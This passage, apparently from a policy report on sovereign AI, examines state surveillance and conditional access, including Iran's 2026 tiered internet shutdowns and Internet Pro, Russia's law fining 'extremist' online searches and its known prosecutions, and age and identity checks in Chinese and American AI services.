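Private American companies therefore scan conversations, identify users and report them, much as China requires its providers to do. None of these published cases involves OpenAI or Anthropic reporting a user for political opinions, although the same systems could be used for that. China's deep synthesis rules, by contrast, cover "negative" information as well as illegal content.

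### Whose government is more dangerous

Supporters of sovereign AI can reasonably reply that people outside the United States who choose ChatGPT over a domestic chatbot exchange one government's access for another's. The CLOUD Act lets American agencies demand data a company controls even if it is stored abroad, so keeping the conversations in Frankfurt or Mumbai would not put them out of reach. The agencies still need a warrant or other legal order, but the user may never learn of it.

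The American government has also gained influence over what companies report. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report "any malicious activity" to the government, according to a letter from the commerce secretary that the German broadcaster DW describes. Officials could interpret that phrase to cover only hacking or much more.

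The American government also sometimes investigates its critics. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* reports on Justice Department subpoenas about social media users who had criticised the immigration agency, ICE. One user's lawyer said some of her client's posts did little more than insult the agency. The digital rights group EFF says ICE has withdrawn some subpoenas after users or companies challenged them. These cases involve social networks, but the government could subpoena a chatbot company for an account holder's name in the same way.

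A foreign provider exposes a user to a second government without ending her exposure to her own, which keeps its access to her phone and may still obtain records by treaty. The two exposures are rarely equally dangerous, because a government can do much more harm with a conversation if it can also arrest the user, dismiss her from a job or question her family.

For a dissident in Iran or Russia, the home government is usually a much greater danger than a foreign one. American officials might read a Russian activist's questions about protest lawyers, but they have little reason to punish her and no police in her city. The foreign service is safer for her unless it has local staff or records that could expose her, as Yahoo's did. A Chinese exile in Berlin who uses DeepSeek is in more danger from China's government than from Germany's, particularly if relatives still live in China. A dissident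 from a close American ally also faces more risk when using an American service, since the two governments may share intelligence.

Officials have different reasons to worry about foreign providers. If a trade negotiator in Brasília drafts her country's position with ChatGPT, her own government is entitled to know what it says, but the American government would gain from reading it. American intelligence law lets the government demand content as well as account details. That is a strong reason to give officials a domestic system, or a foreign one under a contract that keeps the data out of the company's reach. Most people don't hold state secrets, so it doesn't justify moving the whole population onto a domestic chatbot.

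Most ordinary users will never interest either government. They are more likely to face a local police search, a lawsuit or a mistaken report by the company. TechSpot mentions a tire salesman in Michigan whose former employer used his ChatGPT questions about deleted emails against him in court. Where courts are independent and police need a warrant, the provider's nationality probably makes little difference to these users. Without those protections, the home government is more likely than the foreign one to use an old conversation against someone who had no reason to worry about it at the time.

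## Giving different people different access

A government that cannot read someone's conversations with a foreign chatbot may still be able to control whether that person can reach it. Conditional access is access that depends on who a person is, what they have done or what they have proved. In 2026 Iran made access to the foreign internet conditional for most of its people, using its telecom operators and without needing an AI company.

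### From a list of sites to a list of people

For more than a decade, Iran filtered mainly with a blacklist, which blocked listed sites and services and left the rest of the foreign internet open. A whitelist blocks the foreign internet by default, and the state makes exceptions for particular sites or people.

*From Blackout to Whitelist*, an analysis by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, describes how the country's National Information Network carries traffic between Iranian users and Iranian services separately from the gateways to the rest of the world. This lets the authorities close the gateways and leave domestic messaging apps, maps and government websites running. The analysis also describes the SHAHKAR database, which links national identity numbers to SIM cards, and the HAMTA database, which registers phones and other devices.

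With these records, an operator can treat each line differently. A phone identifies its SIM card whenever it joins the network. The operator can look up the card's owner, check whether that person is on an approved list and give the line an access profile. It then allows foreign traffic from approved lines and blocks it from the rest. HAMTA could in principle tie the approval to one handset, so that the card would not work in a friend's phone. The operator doesn't have to read any content, so encryption doesn't prevent this. An ordinary VPN doesn't help blocked users much either, because it also needs a foreign connection.

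ASL19 infers that the databases make such tiers possible, but does not show that operators used them to build their lists. The inference seems sound because Iran's later Internet Pro service required the applicant's national identity number to match the SIM card's owner, and SHAHKAR records that link.

*The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran* (Saremifar, 2026) traces the idea of separate access for favoured people to April 2018, when Iran had just banned Telegram and the culture ministry announced unfiltered internet for 100 approved journalists. Applicants had to give their civil registration details, the name of their outlet and a mobile number. The communications minister at the time accepted that critics' complaints of discrimination were fair, but promised to connect as many journalists as the culture ministry listed. In 2019 the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, which sets internet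 policy, resolved that every interaction on the network should be tied to a verified identity.

Much of this happened without a law. After the protests of November 2019, members of parliament drafted a User Protection Bill to tighten control of the internet. Parliament had still not passed it by 2024, but the authorities had quietly put its main provisions into practice, according to ARTICLE 19 (2024). They moved faster after the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025. That July, a council unanimously approved the rules for a committee to help digital businesses, which NIAC's *Iran Moves Toward Tiered Internet Access Amid Post-War Security Justifications* describes as part of a push for tiered access. By October the government was extending tiered access to universities under an unpublished 32-article council resolution, according to *Digital Repression in Iran* (2025) by Filterwatch, an Iranian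 digital rights organisation that monitors censorship.

### The shutdowns of 2026

Nationwide protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025. According to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026), the country's connections collapsed on 8 January. The blackout lasted 20 days, while the authorities put down the protests and killed thousands of people. Access then returned in stages, first for whitelisted users, according to Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026).

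Traffic had not fully recovered when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* reports that traffic on the three main operators dropped suddenly at about 07:00 UTC and fell almost to zero before noon. In January the domestic network had gone down too, but this time it worked from the start, and the news agency Tasnim soon published a list of domestic websites meant to cover people's daily needs.

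Newsrooms, certain government systems and holders of "white SIM" cards kept their foreign access throughout the outage. These cards are exempt from the usual restrictions, and the state gives them to senior officials and others it trusts. For everyone else, access stood at roughly 1 per cent of its pre-war level, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks reported by SBS (2026). NetBlocks called the outage the longest nationwide one ever recorded.

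The technical evidence is consistent with a whitelist of approved users. The routes that announce Iranian networks to the rest of the internet mostly stayed up, so Iran had evidently filtered traffic rather than physically disconnecting, though this would also be true if it had filtered everyone. ASL19 adds that the small amount of remaining traffic grew gradually in March and April, which is consistent with the authorities adding approved users. It also points to social media accounts that kept posting during the shutdowns, though some of their owners may have been abroad or on satellite connections. The sale of official exemptions is stronger evidence of a whitelist than the traffic growth or the accounts.

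### Who could buy Internet Pro

The exemption people could buy was called Internet Pro. Reports of it first appeared on 25 February, three days before the war. According to Filterwatch, a customer bought a special SIM card for 2,178,000 tomans, or about $11. After that, ordinary foreign traffic cost 8,000 tomans per gigabyte, and traffic to blocked sites and services cost 40,000. At first, only one operator offered it, and only to the first 500 people who registered.

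To charge five times as much for blocked sites, the operator has to meter that traffic separately for each subscriber, so it presumably has a record of how much each named customer uses services that the government bans.

Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* describes how people applied. An applicant needed a business, an operating licence or a trader's commercial card, and submitted personal and business details through the operator's website. The operator checked that the national identity number matched the SIM card's owner. Some merchants also had to apply in person at the Chamber of Commerce. Approved customers accepted responsibility for how they used the connection. They often received a fixed internet address, which makes it easier to trace activity to one subscriber.

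By spring there were several grades of access. Saremifar analysed a table of them that had circulated among researchers:

| Group | What the connection opened | How people qualified |
|---|---|---|
| White SIM holders | Apparently everything | Selection by the state |
| Journalists | Telegram, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, with WhatsApp for one list but apparently not another | A place on an approved list |
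| Academics | Material for research, with professors first in line | Employment at a university |
| Traders and businesses | The protocols that companies use for private links to foreign offices and servers | A commercial card, or an introduction by an organisation |
| Ordinary users | Roughly the filtered internet of before the war | Identity check, signed undertaking and payment |

Saremifar had to work out what some of the table's terse labels meant, but other evidence supports the general picture. Three customers of the largest mobile operator, MCI, told Filterwatch that from 4 April they could use WhatsApp, which the operator had enabled for "business needs", but still could not use Telegram. Many Internet Pro customers still needed a VPN for Instagram, X and YouTube, according to a Filterwatch researcher in DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026).

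Officials had defended the shutdown as a wartime security measure, yet the last row of the table shows that ordinary users could regain roughly their prewar access, still subject to the blacklist, by paying about ten times the earlier price. Saremifar asks why the same connection became safe once the state had sold it, and suggests that the difference was knowing who the buyer was, because security agencies can trace, warn or disconnect a user whose name they know. That is plausible, but the operators' need for revenue could also explain the sales, and both motives could have been present.

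The tiers also left out many people with a good reason to be online. DW mentions students, and women in small towns who had supported their families by selling dried fruit or handmade clothes over the internet. A 19-year-old engineering student told DW she was not sure she would accept Internet Pro if offered it, since it identifies every user by national identity number and phone number. She kept buying VPN access on the black market.

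### Withdrawing access from one person

These grades depended on people's occupation, connections and money. There is some evidence that the authorities also cut off individuals for what they had done. After the January protests, Filterwatch collected several cases of journalists and ordinary users whose SIM cards were suspended without notice. Their operators referred them to the judiciary. Some were told that their online activity had been "flagged" and that they would have to delete material or sign an undertaking to get their line back.

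Filterwatch gives no total, and the cases seem to concern things people had published. But they show the state making access conditional for an identifiable person, by withdrawing a connection because of that person's conduct and stating what they had to do to get it back. Some journalists also reported losing their white access. Irancell, the second large mobile operator, responded that operators only distribute the internet and have no part in setting anyone's level of access.

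### Leaks and disputes

In practice, people could get around these restrictions. On 2 March, VPN sellers on Telegram began advertising a code that MCI customers could dial to buy unfiltered access for about 40,000 tomans per gigabyte. The code belonged to the "Stable Communication Network", an internal MCI project meant for selected groups. Filterwatch heard that companies involved in the filtering, at least one of which also did business in the VPN market, may have leaked it. MCI deactivated the published codes but, according to Filterwatch's sources, continued with new ones.

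The checks on Internet Pro were also weak. Anyone with a business licence and enough money could get it, whatever they planned to use it for. Photographs showed what appeared to be an MCI booth selling it in person.

Others avoided the tiers by buying access on the black market. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users inside Iran. In the first week or two of the war, open access seemed limited to journalists and people with the right institutional ties. From the second week, sellers offered "configurations", connection profiles that reached the open internet by unusual routes, for 4 million to 7 million rials per gigabyte. Before the war, getting round the filters had cost about 100,000 rials per gigabyte. Ten rials make a toman, so the black-market price was also at least ten times what Internet Pro charged for blocked sites.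 Ten interviews are a small sample, but such a large price gap gave anyone with an official connection a strong reason to resell it.

Officials also disagreed about the scheme. The government's spokesperson said the Supreme National Security Council had approved Internet Pro to keep businesses running in a crisis. A deputy communications minister called it an emergency measure whose terms security officials had set outside the ministry. After reports of corruption and discrimination, the head of the judiciary ordered the prosecutor general to investigate, and inspectors summoned MCI's chief executive.

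Some of the pressure for tiered access came from business. In the first days of the war, the head of a commission in the national computer trade association publicly urged the government to give digital companies separate bandwidth and access. The shutdown was costing an estimated $30 million to $40 million a day, according to a Chamber of Commerce member in Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Exempting the companies that lose the most makes it easier for a government to keep everyone else offline for longer.

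### Reconnection and the bill

Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) recounts that President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a special committee on 12 May. Eleven of its fifteen members met on 25 May and voted nine to two to restore access. Foreign traffic began to return the next day, after 88 days of shutdown. Four complainants persuaded an administrative court to suspend the resolution that had created the committee, but reconnection continued. One of them, Rasoul Jalili, had argued on television that month that users should have to identify themselves and that different parts of society should get different levels of access.

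Iran's internet was only partly restored to its pre-January state. By 29 May, traffic had reached about 60 per cent of its earlier volume. MCI texted Internet Pro customers that they could switch the service off and keep their unused data, but some people still received advertisements for it and could buy it by dialling a code.

Ordinary filtering is much easier to get around than a whitelist. Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) reports a government-commissioned survey from June 2026 in which 74.4 per cent of internet users relied on VPNs or similar tools and 71.5 per cent used foreign social media. Under the whitelist a few months earlier, almost nobody outside the approved groups could connect to such platforms.

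Parliament has meanwhile returned to legislation, and on 26 August 2026 lawmakers received a new draft of the "Regulation of Cyberspace" plan. Filterwatch (2025) described an earlier version by a group led by the hardline member Hamid Rasaee. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Iran pojačava kontrolu nad internetom novim zakonom* reports that the new draft omits some of the most disputed parts of the old User Protection Bill and puts the country's internet gateways under the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, whose members the supreme leader chooses. Critics think the aim is unchanged, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

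The latest news of the bill comes from opposition outlets. *Iran Regime Revives Internet Control Plan as Power Struggle Deepens* (Aslani, 2026) links the revived plan to wider identity checks. *Iranian Regime’s Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026) cites a 29 October report in the Tehran newspaper Etemad that a special committee of parliament was reviewing the bill. Iran built all its tiers without the bill, so passing it would change who decides more than what the state can do. A president's committee would find it harder to overrule a council that controlled the gateways by law.

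### Whether the privileges included AI

Neither Saremifar's table nor Filterwatch's accounts of Internet Pro list an AI service among the things approved users could reach, but some of these users probably could reach one. The ordinary tier carried general foreign traffic, and Saremifar thinks the business tier would have let companies use foreign cloud services and programming interfaces, through which AI developers also sell their models to other firms.

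Iranians with government permission to connect beyond the country's network would then have met a second barrier, because the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Iran and can block connections from Iranian internet addresses. Filterwatch describes the Internet Pro card as coming with an international address, which might have let users get around this barrier by hiding their location from the companies.

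Iran rationed access to the foreign internet by identity, without using domestic AI. If people with privileged connections could use foreign AI, it was because they could reach the foreign internet. A state that controls its telecom operators can therefore grant or withdraw access to foreign AI for each subscriber line, whoever builds the models. This weakens the claim that states need sovereign AI to ration access.

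A domestic AI provider could still give a state finer control over what different people can access. Filterwatch imagines Iran going further, for instance by letting men read only about men's health and women only about women's. A network operator could do that only crudely, by blocking whole websites. A chatbot company could vary the answers within a single service, using one written instruction for each group of accounts, if it knew which users were men.

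### Age and identity inside AI services

China already requires providers of human-like AI companions to treat users differently by age. Under rules in force since 15 July 2026, they must offer a separate mode for minors and collect users' ages and guardian or emergency contacts.

The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 outlines how such a mode would work. Guardians could receive warnings about risks, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit the time spent. If the provider suspected that a user was a minor, it would switch the account to the restricted mode and let the user appeal. So a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old could type the same sentence into the same app and get different replies because the state required it.

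Most parents would support a minors' mode. It applies to an age group, and nothing in the rules suggests extending it to groups such as people with a record of protest. But once a company has built one restricted version and tied it to verified accounts, building another would not be technically hard.

Foreign companies have built much the same thing. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. Its software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter limits on material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive a warning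 if OpenAI thinks the child may be in acute distress.

OpenAI also asks for identity documents in some cases where it is worried about misuse. In April 2025 it began requiring developers to verify their organisation with a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. The document had to come from a country that OpenAI supports, and could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 the company added identity checks for people who wanted to use its models for advanced cybersecurity work, because the same skills are useful to both defenders and attackers.

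The companies' country bans are much blunter, shutting out dissidents and security officers alike. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in China, Russia or Iran. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China. The bans also leave these countries' governments with less to block, because the services already refuse their users.

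| Condition | Who sets it | What it depends on | What a refused person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Pro | Iranian security bodies, through operators | Occupation, identity and money | Buy on the black market |
| Minors' mode for AI companions | The Chinese state, through providers | Age | Appeal, or use an ordinary chatbot |
| Age prediction in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Behaviour and stated age | Prove their age, or use another chatbot |
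| Identity check for advanced models | OpenAI | A government document | Use another company's model or an open-weight one |
| Country ban | The company, sometimes because of sanctions | Location or ownership | Use a VPN, or another company's model |

### When a company's condition becomes a state's

Someone who doesn't want to show OpenAI a passport can try a rival or download an open-weight model. But a condition set by a state normally applies to every provider within its reach, and evading it may be a crime. A state can also do more than a company once it knows who a user is. OpenAI can close the user's account, while a state can also suspend their phone line or summon them to court.

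The distinction is less clear when companies sell access on terms the state sets. Iranians bought Internet Pro packages from phone companies, but according to a member of parliament whom Saremifar cites, security institutions decided how much of the internet customers could reach. A customer who was turned down could not go to a rival operator, because all the operators answered to the same institutions.

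States can also make use of the conditions that companies set on access. Legislators may make a voluntary check compulsory, as they may well do with age checks, since companies that already run them cannot easily argue that they are impossible. Police may demand the records that the check produced. A government can also tell a company whom to exclude, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models. Anthropic had already been choosing which countries to exclude for years. The suspension lasted a few weeks, and the government attached a reporting duty to the restoration of access.

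Such an order is hard to carry out precisely unless the company knows its users' nationality, so it gives companies a reason to collect more identity documents than their own safety rules require. Once companies have those documents, later orders can apply to a narrower set of users.

The order worked so quickly because Anthropic is an American company. Iran's government could not have given Anthropic such an order, and could have kept its own citizens from using the company's models only by blocking them at the network. The episode is therefore better evidence than Iran's shutdowns that control over a domestic AI company helps a state ration access to AI. However, the order applied to a broad class of people rather than to selected individuals, and most of those it shut out lived abroad and could not vote against the US government.

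## Punishing people for what they look up

A government can also leave a foreign service open and punish people for how they use it. In July 2025 the Russian parliament made it an offence to search for "extremist" material online, with or without a VPN. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, told deputies that this would limit the spread of such material while avoiding a block on large Western platforms "at least for now", according to Meduza's *Russia passes law penalizing online searches for ‘extremist’ content, including via VPNs* (2025). The law did not require Google's cooperation, because it penalizes users.

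### What Article 13.53 requires

The offence, in force since 1 September 2025, is Article 13.53 of Russia's Code of Administrative Offences and carries a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 rubles (roughly $40 to $65). Lawmakers added the article to a transport and logistics bill at a late stage, which left little time for public debate.

To convict someone, a court has to find that the person deliberately searched for extremist material and knew it was extremist. Meduza's *The crime of reading* points out that the law joins searching and access with "and", so the prosecution probably also has to prove that the person gained access to the material. In that case, typing in a banned title without opening anything would not be enough. A good motive is no defence, and the head of the Safe Internet League, which lobbies for censorship, complained that her group would have to stop looking for extremist communities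 to report.

The Justice Ministry's list of extremist materials had more than 5,400 entries in July 2025, according to CPJ's *Russia gearing up to prosecute internet users for searching ‘extremist’ content* (2025). It includes books, religious texts, films and songs. One entry is a poster of a person resembling President Vladimir Putin in make-up, according to Russia.Post's *Russia Introduces New Censorship Law and Even the Censors Are Complaining* (2025).

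Unlisted material can also qualify, although Shadayev told parliament that only listed items counted. The article refers both to the list and to the much broader definition in Russia's extremism law. Mikhail Akhmetyev of the SOVA Center, a Russian group that studies how the state uses extremism laws, gives an example in Caucasian Knot's *Analysts have assessed two cases of Chechen residents being prosecuted* (2026). Police in Chechnya charged a man over two Telegram channels that were not on the list, although a court had declared the movement behind one of them extremist.

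Akhmetyev also thinks nobody can know the whole list by heart, which should make knowledge hard to prove. But the political analyst Mikhail Vinogradov, quoted by Russia.Post, wrote that in current practice a sincere confession of intent is sufficient evidence.

The law's text also does not settle whether repeated searches are one offence or several, according to a Russian law article, *Article 13.53 of the Code of Administrative Offenses of the Russian Federation* (2026). Twenty searches in an evening might therefore cost someone 3,000 rubles or 60,000. This could matter more for chatbots, since a single conversation can easily contain twenty questions on one subject.

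Democracies have sometimes punished reading as well. *Ищете запрещенную музыку через VPN?* (Antipov, 2026) compares the Russian law with several others. Since 2019, British law has explicitly made it an offence to view material online that would be useful to a terrorist, unless the viewer has a reasonable excuse, such as journalism. France introduced prison terms of up to two years for regularly visiting terrorist websites, but its Constitutional Council struck the offence down twice in 2017. The Russian law carries a much lighter penalty, but it covers far more material, and a single search can be enough to break it.

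### The case of Sergei Glukhikh

On 24 September 2025, Sergei Glukhikh, a 20-year-old nurse, was riding a bus to work in Kamensk-Uralsky, a city in the Urals. According to the police, he searched Google for "Azov brigade" on his iPhone and looked at the image results. Azov is a Ukrainian unit with far-right origins that is now part of Ukraine's national guard, and Russia classes it as a terrorist organisation.

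OVD-Info (2025), a Russian group that monitors political persecution, reports his lawyer's account of what followed. Strangers phoned Glukhikh while he was still on the bus and suggested meeting near the hospital to discuss alternative civilian service. When he arrived, they drove him to the FSB, which held him for two hours, copied everything on his phone and let him go. On 8 October the FSB picked him up again and took him to the police, who charged him.

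Accounts differ on how the FSB knew about the search. Mediazona's *Searched and about to be fined* (2025) reports that the lawyer, Sergei Barsukov, initially said an internet provider had volunteered the information. Glukhikh's mobile operator, T2, denied handing over his search history. Meduza's *Russian officials are prosecuting their first case over an ‘illegal Internet search’* adds that T2 could not have read the query, because both Google and Yandex encrypt their connections. At most, T2 could have confirmed that he was using a search engine at that time. It would have learned no more if he had used Yandex or a Russian chatbot.

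A police captain testified that the police had received a report from an "unidentified person", according to OC Media's *Chechen court registers Russia’s second administrative case based solely on internet search*. In another version, reported in The Moscow Times' *First Russian Fined for Googling ‘Extremist’ Content* (2025), a police officer told the judge that an FSB officer sitting next to Glukhikh on the bus had noticed what he was looking at. The FSB's witness would not explain, calling details of its methods a state secret, but confirmed that Glukhikh had already been "on the FSB's radar".

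If the FSB was already planning to detain Glukhikh, it could have found that morning's online search when it copied his phone, without intercepting anything. Akhmetyev reconstructs the case in much this way. This explanation is not certain, because the police report gave the exact place of the online search as well as the time, and a browser history would not normally show the place. Glukhikh might have told officers the place during questioning, or they might have used location data.

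A domestic search engine would have given the FSB another way to find him. Yandex could have matched the query to an account, and the FSB could have demanded that record or perhaps looked it up through direct access. Google may have kept a similar record, but the FSB could not easily have obtained it. A log from Yandex's Alisa or Sber's GigaChat might have been more revealing than a search record, because people tend to ask chatbots full questions and then ask follow-up questions.

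Mediazona reported that the original file contained only two pictures and interrogation transcripts. OVD-Info describes photographs of the phone's screen that showed searches for Azov and other nationalist groups, and a selfie with an Azov symbol over it. Barsukov dismissed screenshots of the searches circulating on Telegram as fake. If the pictures did come from the phone, Glukhikh's choice of search engine made little difference. The choice would have mattered if he had deleted his history, since a domestic company might still have had a copy that the police could get.

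On 6 November the court returned the file to the police. Meduza reports that the judge found the police had not shown that Glukhikh had malicious intent, while The Moscow Times attributes the decision to confusion between Russia's several lists of extremist material. The original police report had not identified which banned material Glukhikh found. In December, officers rewrote the report in front of him and his lawyer, according to Sakharov.fr's *Police officers have modified the official report in a case* (2025). The new version dropped a second group, the Russian Volunteer Corps, and named Azov insignia that a court had declared extremist in 2015.

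This part of the case might have been harder to prove if Glukhikh had used a chatbot. The log would show exactly what he had read, but an answer the model had just written would not itself be on the ministry's list. If the chatbot had refused to answer, as Russian models often do on political subjects, he would have searched for material without gaining access to any. On Meduza's reading of the article, that would probably not be an offence. Heavier filtering by a domestic chatbot may therefore give its users fewer chances to break this law.

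On 10 December 2025 the judge fined Glukhikh 3,000 rubles, or less than $40. He had denied guilt and did not attend. According to his lawyer, he also had to leave his hospital job after people there "hounded" him.

### What evidence costs

Earlier prosecutions over social media posts are a better guide to what a domestic provider changes. Mediazona's *Taken swiftly, so he wouldn’t have time to delete anything* (2019) describes how Russian investigators tried to prove who owned accounts on foreign services. The Russian network VK cooperated with the police, but Facebook had no office in Russia, and officers in one Crimean case said this was why they had not sent it a request. Their evidence was that they had opened the account on the suspect's phone and asked him whether it was his. The judge accepted this and jailed him for 12 days.

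To show that a Facebook account belonged to Konstantin Ishutov, a blogger in Cheboksary, investigators ordered a DNA test on a bicycle helmet because he was wearing one in the profile picture. In Kurgan, police asked Interpol for help identifying Telegram users, but the machine translation of their request turned the city's name into "mound". They instead found their main suspect by noticing that a VK user had the same profile picture as one of the Telegram users. Foreign providers therefore made investigations slower and more expensive but often didn't prevent a conviction.

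That extra cost matters more for small offences. Ishutov's lawyer said that about twelve tests were ordered in his case, at 10,000 rubles each. Together they would cost 40 times as much as Glukhikh's fine. Police are unlikely to spend that much on a web search, so they need evidence that is nearly free, such as a phone they have already seized or records that a domestic company supplies on request. Domestic providers would probably help most if Russia wanted to punish thousands of people for minor searches, but it has shown no sign of trying to do so.

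### The known cases

Mediazona checked the websites of nearly all the relevant Russian courts in November 2025 and found only the Glukhikh case. By late June 2026 there were five known cases in three regions, according to Caucasian Knot's *A second Chechen resident has been charged* (2026). Later reports bring the total to seven or eight.

| Reported | Region | Person | What they looked for | Reported outcome |
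|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Sverdlovsk | Man, 20 | Azov insignia | 3,000-ruble fine |
| January 2026 | Chechnya | Man, 29 | Two Telegram channels | Case sent to court |
| February 2026 | Kemerovo | Boy, 16 | Material on the federal list | 3,000-ruble fine, which his parents must pay |
| By June 2026 | Kemerovo | Not reported | Not reported | Case opened |
| June 2026 | Chechnya | Man, 22 | Not reported | Case sent to court |
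| August 2026 | Kurgan | Man, 19 | A banned song | Police charge |
| October–November 2026 | Moscow region | Man, 18 | Not reported | Fine of unknown size |
| December 2026 | Chechnya | Man born in 2002 | A banned movement's Telegram channel | 3,000-ruble fine |

Lenta.ru's *В Подмосковье назначили первый штраф за поиск запрещенной информации в сети* (2026) gives the details of the Kemerovo boy's fine and the Moscow region fine, and the online newspaper Vek gives the Moscow region man's age. RIA Novosti's *Жителя Чечни оштрафовали за поиск экстремистского Telegram-канала* (2026) reports the latest case. The man in that case may be the one charged in Chechnya in June, although the reported ages do not quite match. He knew the movement was banned, and he was fined even though he opened its channel out of curiosity.

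Seven or eight cases in 15 months is strong evidence that Russia is not prosecuting these searches en masse. On the day the upper house approved the law, people searched Yandex for "extremist materials" more than 80,000 times, compared with the usual 200 to 300, according to a Telegram channel that Russia.Post cites. Those searches were legal, but they suggest how many people the authorities could identify by searching one domestic company's records for a keyword. If the authorities were fining everyone who made a suspicious query, there would presumably be thousands of cases.

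The number of known cases is much weaker evidence of how many searches the FSB can see. It might read far more searches than it prosecutes, or use what it finds to decide whom to watch or to build more serious charges. Some cases may also have gone unreported. But nobody has shown that a search engine or chatbot company supplied the evidence in any of the known cases. The man in Kurgan had used a VPN, which should have hidden the song from his telecom operator. The police said only that their anti-extremism officers had identified him during operational work.

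Selective prosecution fits the evidence better. Before the law passed, the lawyer Anastasia Burakova predicted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Extreme fines* (2025) that the state would lack the resources to track everyone. She thought the people most at risk would be activists under surveillance, staff of independent media, and anyone whose device the security forces got hold of. Glukhikh was already under surveillance and lost control of his phone. Little is known about how the police chose the others. Chechnya has about 1 per cent of Russia's population and two or three of the cases, but with so few cases this could easily reflect chance or the work of one energetic police unit.

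Neighbouring Belarus now routinely prosecutes people for what they read. Aliaksan Pushkina of Zerkalo, an independent Belarusian news outlet, told Meduza that such cases number in the thousands. The authorities search phones in raids and street checks, and a subscription to a banned Telegram channel can be enough for an arrest. Pushkina's estimate also includes people who saved screenshots or liked posts, but it still suggests that a state can punish many readers of a foreign service if its police are willing to search enough phones.

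### Whether the threat changes what people look up

A law that is rarely enforced may still deter people. Index on Censorship's *Russia* calls Article 13.53 a "bogeyman" because googling the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny sets off no alarm, but the news coverage leaves people thinking that such searches are forbidden. Before the law passed, a representative of the Russian digital rights group Setevye Svobody, who opposed it, predicted to CPJ that tens of millions of users would give up unofficial sources. The jump in Yandex searches shows that people noticed the law, but not that they stopped reading anything.

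The best measurements come from the United States. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about the National Security Agency's monitoring of the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then dropped by nearly 30 per cent and kept falling, so the effect did not seem to wear off during the study period.

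Views might have fallen for other reasons. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so some decline was likely anyway. Penney tried to account for such problems by comparing the articles with less sensitive ones, whose views did not fall in the same way. But the study counts page views rather than people, so it cannot show who stopped reading or why.

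Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked at Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries. They had asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the American government. After the disclosures, searches for the terms rated risky fell relative to the others. The drop was only a few per cent, much smaller than the one Penney found. It also occurred outside the United States, where most users had little to fear from American police.

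Together, the studies make it fairly likely that publicity about surveillance reduces some searches even when the government punishes nobody for them. The effect in Russia might be larger, since Russians face a penalty, or smaller, since many already assumed the FSB was watching. Wikipedia publishes its page views, so someone could repeat Penney's test on Russian articles about banned groups.

No comparable study of chatbot users seems to exist yet. People may be more cautious with a chatbot that requires a verified phone number. But a chatbot can feel like a private conversation, and users may tell it things they would never type into a search box. Moving people from foreign to domestic chatbots might make them censor themselves more, but this is a guess based on research on search engines and Wikipedia.

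### Penalties for questions to an AI

None of the reports about Article 13.53 mentions a chatbot. The wording seems broad enough to cover using one, at least when a user asks it to find a banned song or video and then opens the result. The article applies only to internet searches, so a question to a model running offline on someone's own computer would apparently fall outside it.

There is no well-documented case in China or Russia of a court punishing someone only for asking an AI system a question. The usual known consequence is that the company refuses to answer or suspends the account. People could be punished without the public learning of it, particularly in China, where police can question or warn people without going to court. Domestic chatbots may also refuse so many political questions that officials see little need to punish the people who ask them.

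China has punished people for publishing what an AI wrote. In May 2023 police in Gansu province said they had detained a man surnamed Hong, whom they accused of using ChatGPT to write false reports that a train crash had killed nine people. He had posted them through accounts on a Baidu publishing platform. The police started from the published articles, so they did not need to get his prompts from OpenAI. Under Chinese law he could have faced the same accusation if he had written the reports himself.

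Courts elsewhere have treated chatbot questions as evidence of other offences, as with the Missouri student who had damaged the cars. The closest case to punishing someone for a prompt itself may be the Florida arrest that followed Anthropic's report of a threat against a sheriff's office. The user had apparently made the threat only to a chatbot, but the police were responding to a threat of violence, not a request for information.

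## Whether a domestic substitute makes foreign AI easier to shut out

China reopened GitHub within days of blocking it in 2013, after Chinese programmers protested. If they could have moved their work to an equally good Chinese site, the government might well have kept the block. Similarly, a domestic chatbot makes blocking foreign ones less disruptive, though it doesn't give a government any new way to block them. The block then moves people to a service where the government can more easily identify them and filter the answers they get.

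### What the argument requires

In a hypothetical example, 20 million people use a foreign chatbot that is worth 1,000 rubles a month to each of them. If they have no alternative, blocking it costs them 20 billion rubles a month. If a domestic chatbot is 80 per cent as useful, the cost falls to 4 billion, and the government can expect fewer complaints from users and employers. But if 40 per cent of users get around the block, only 12 million move to the domestic service. The other 8 million probably include many of the people the government most wants to watch.

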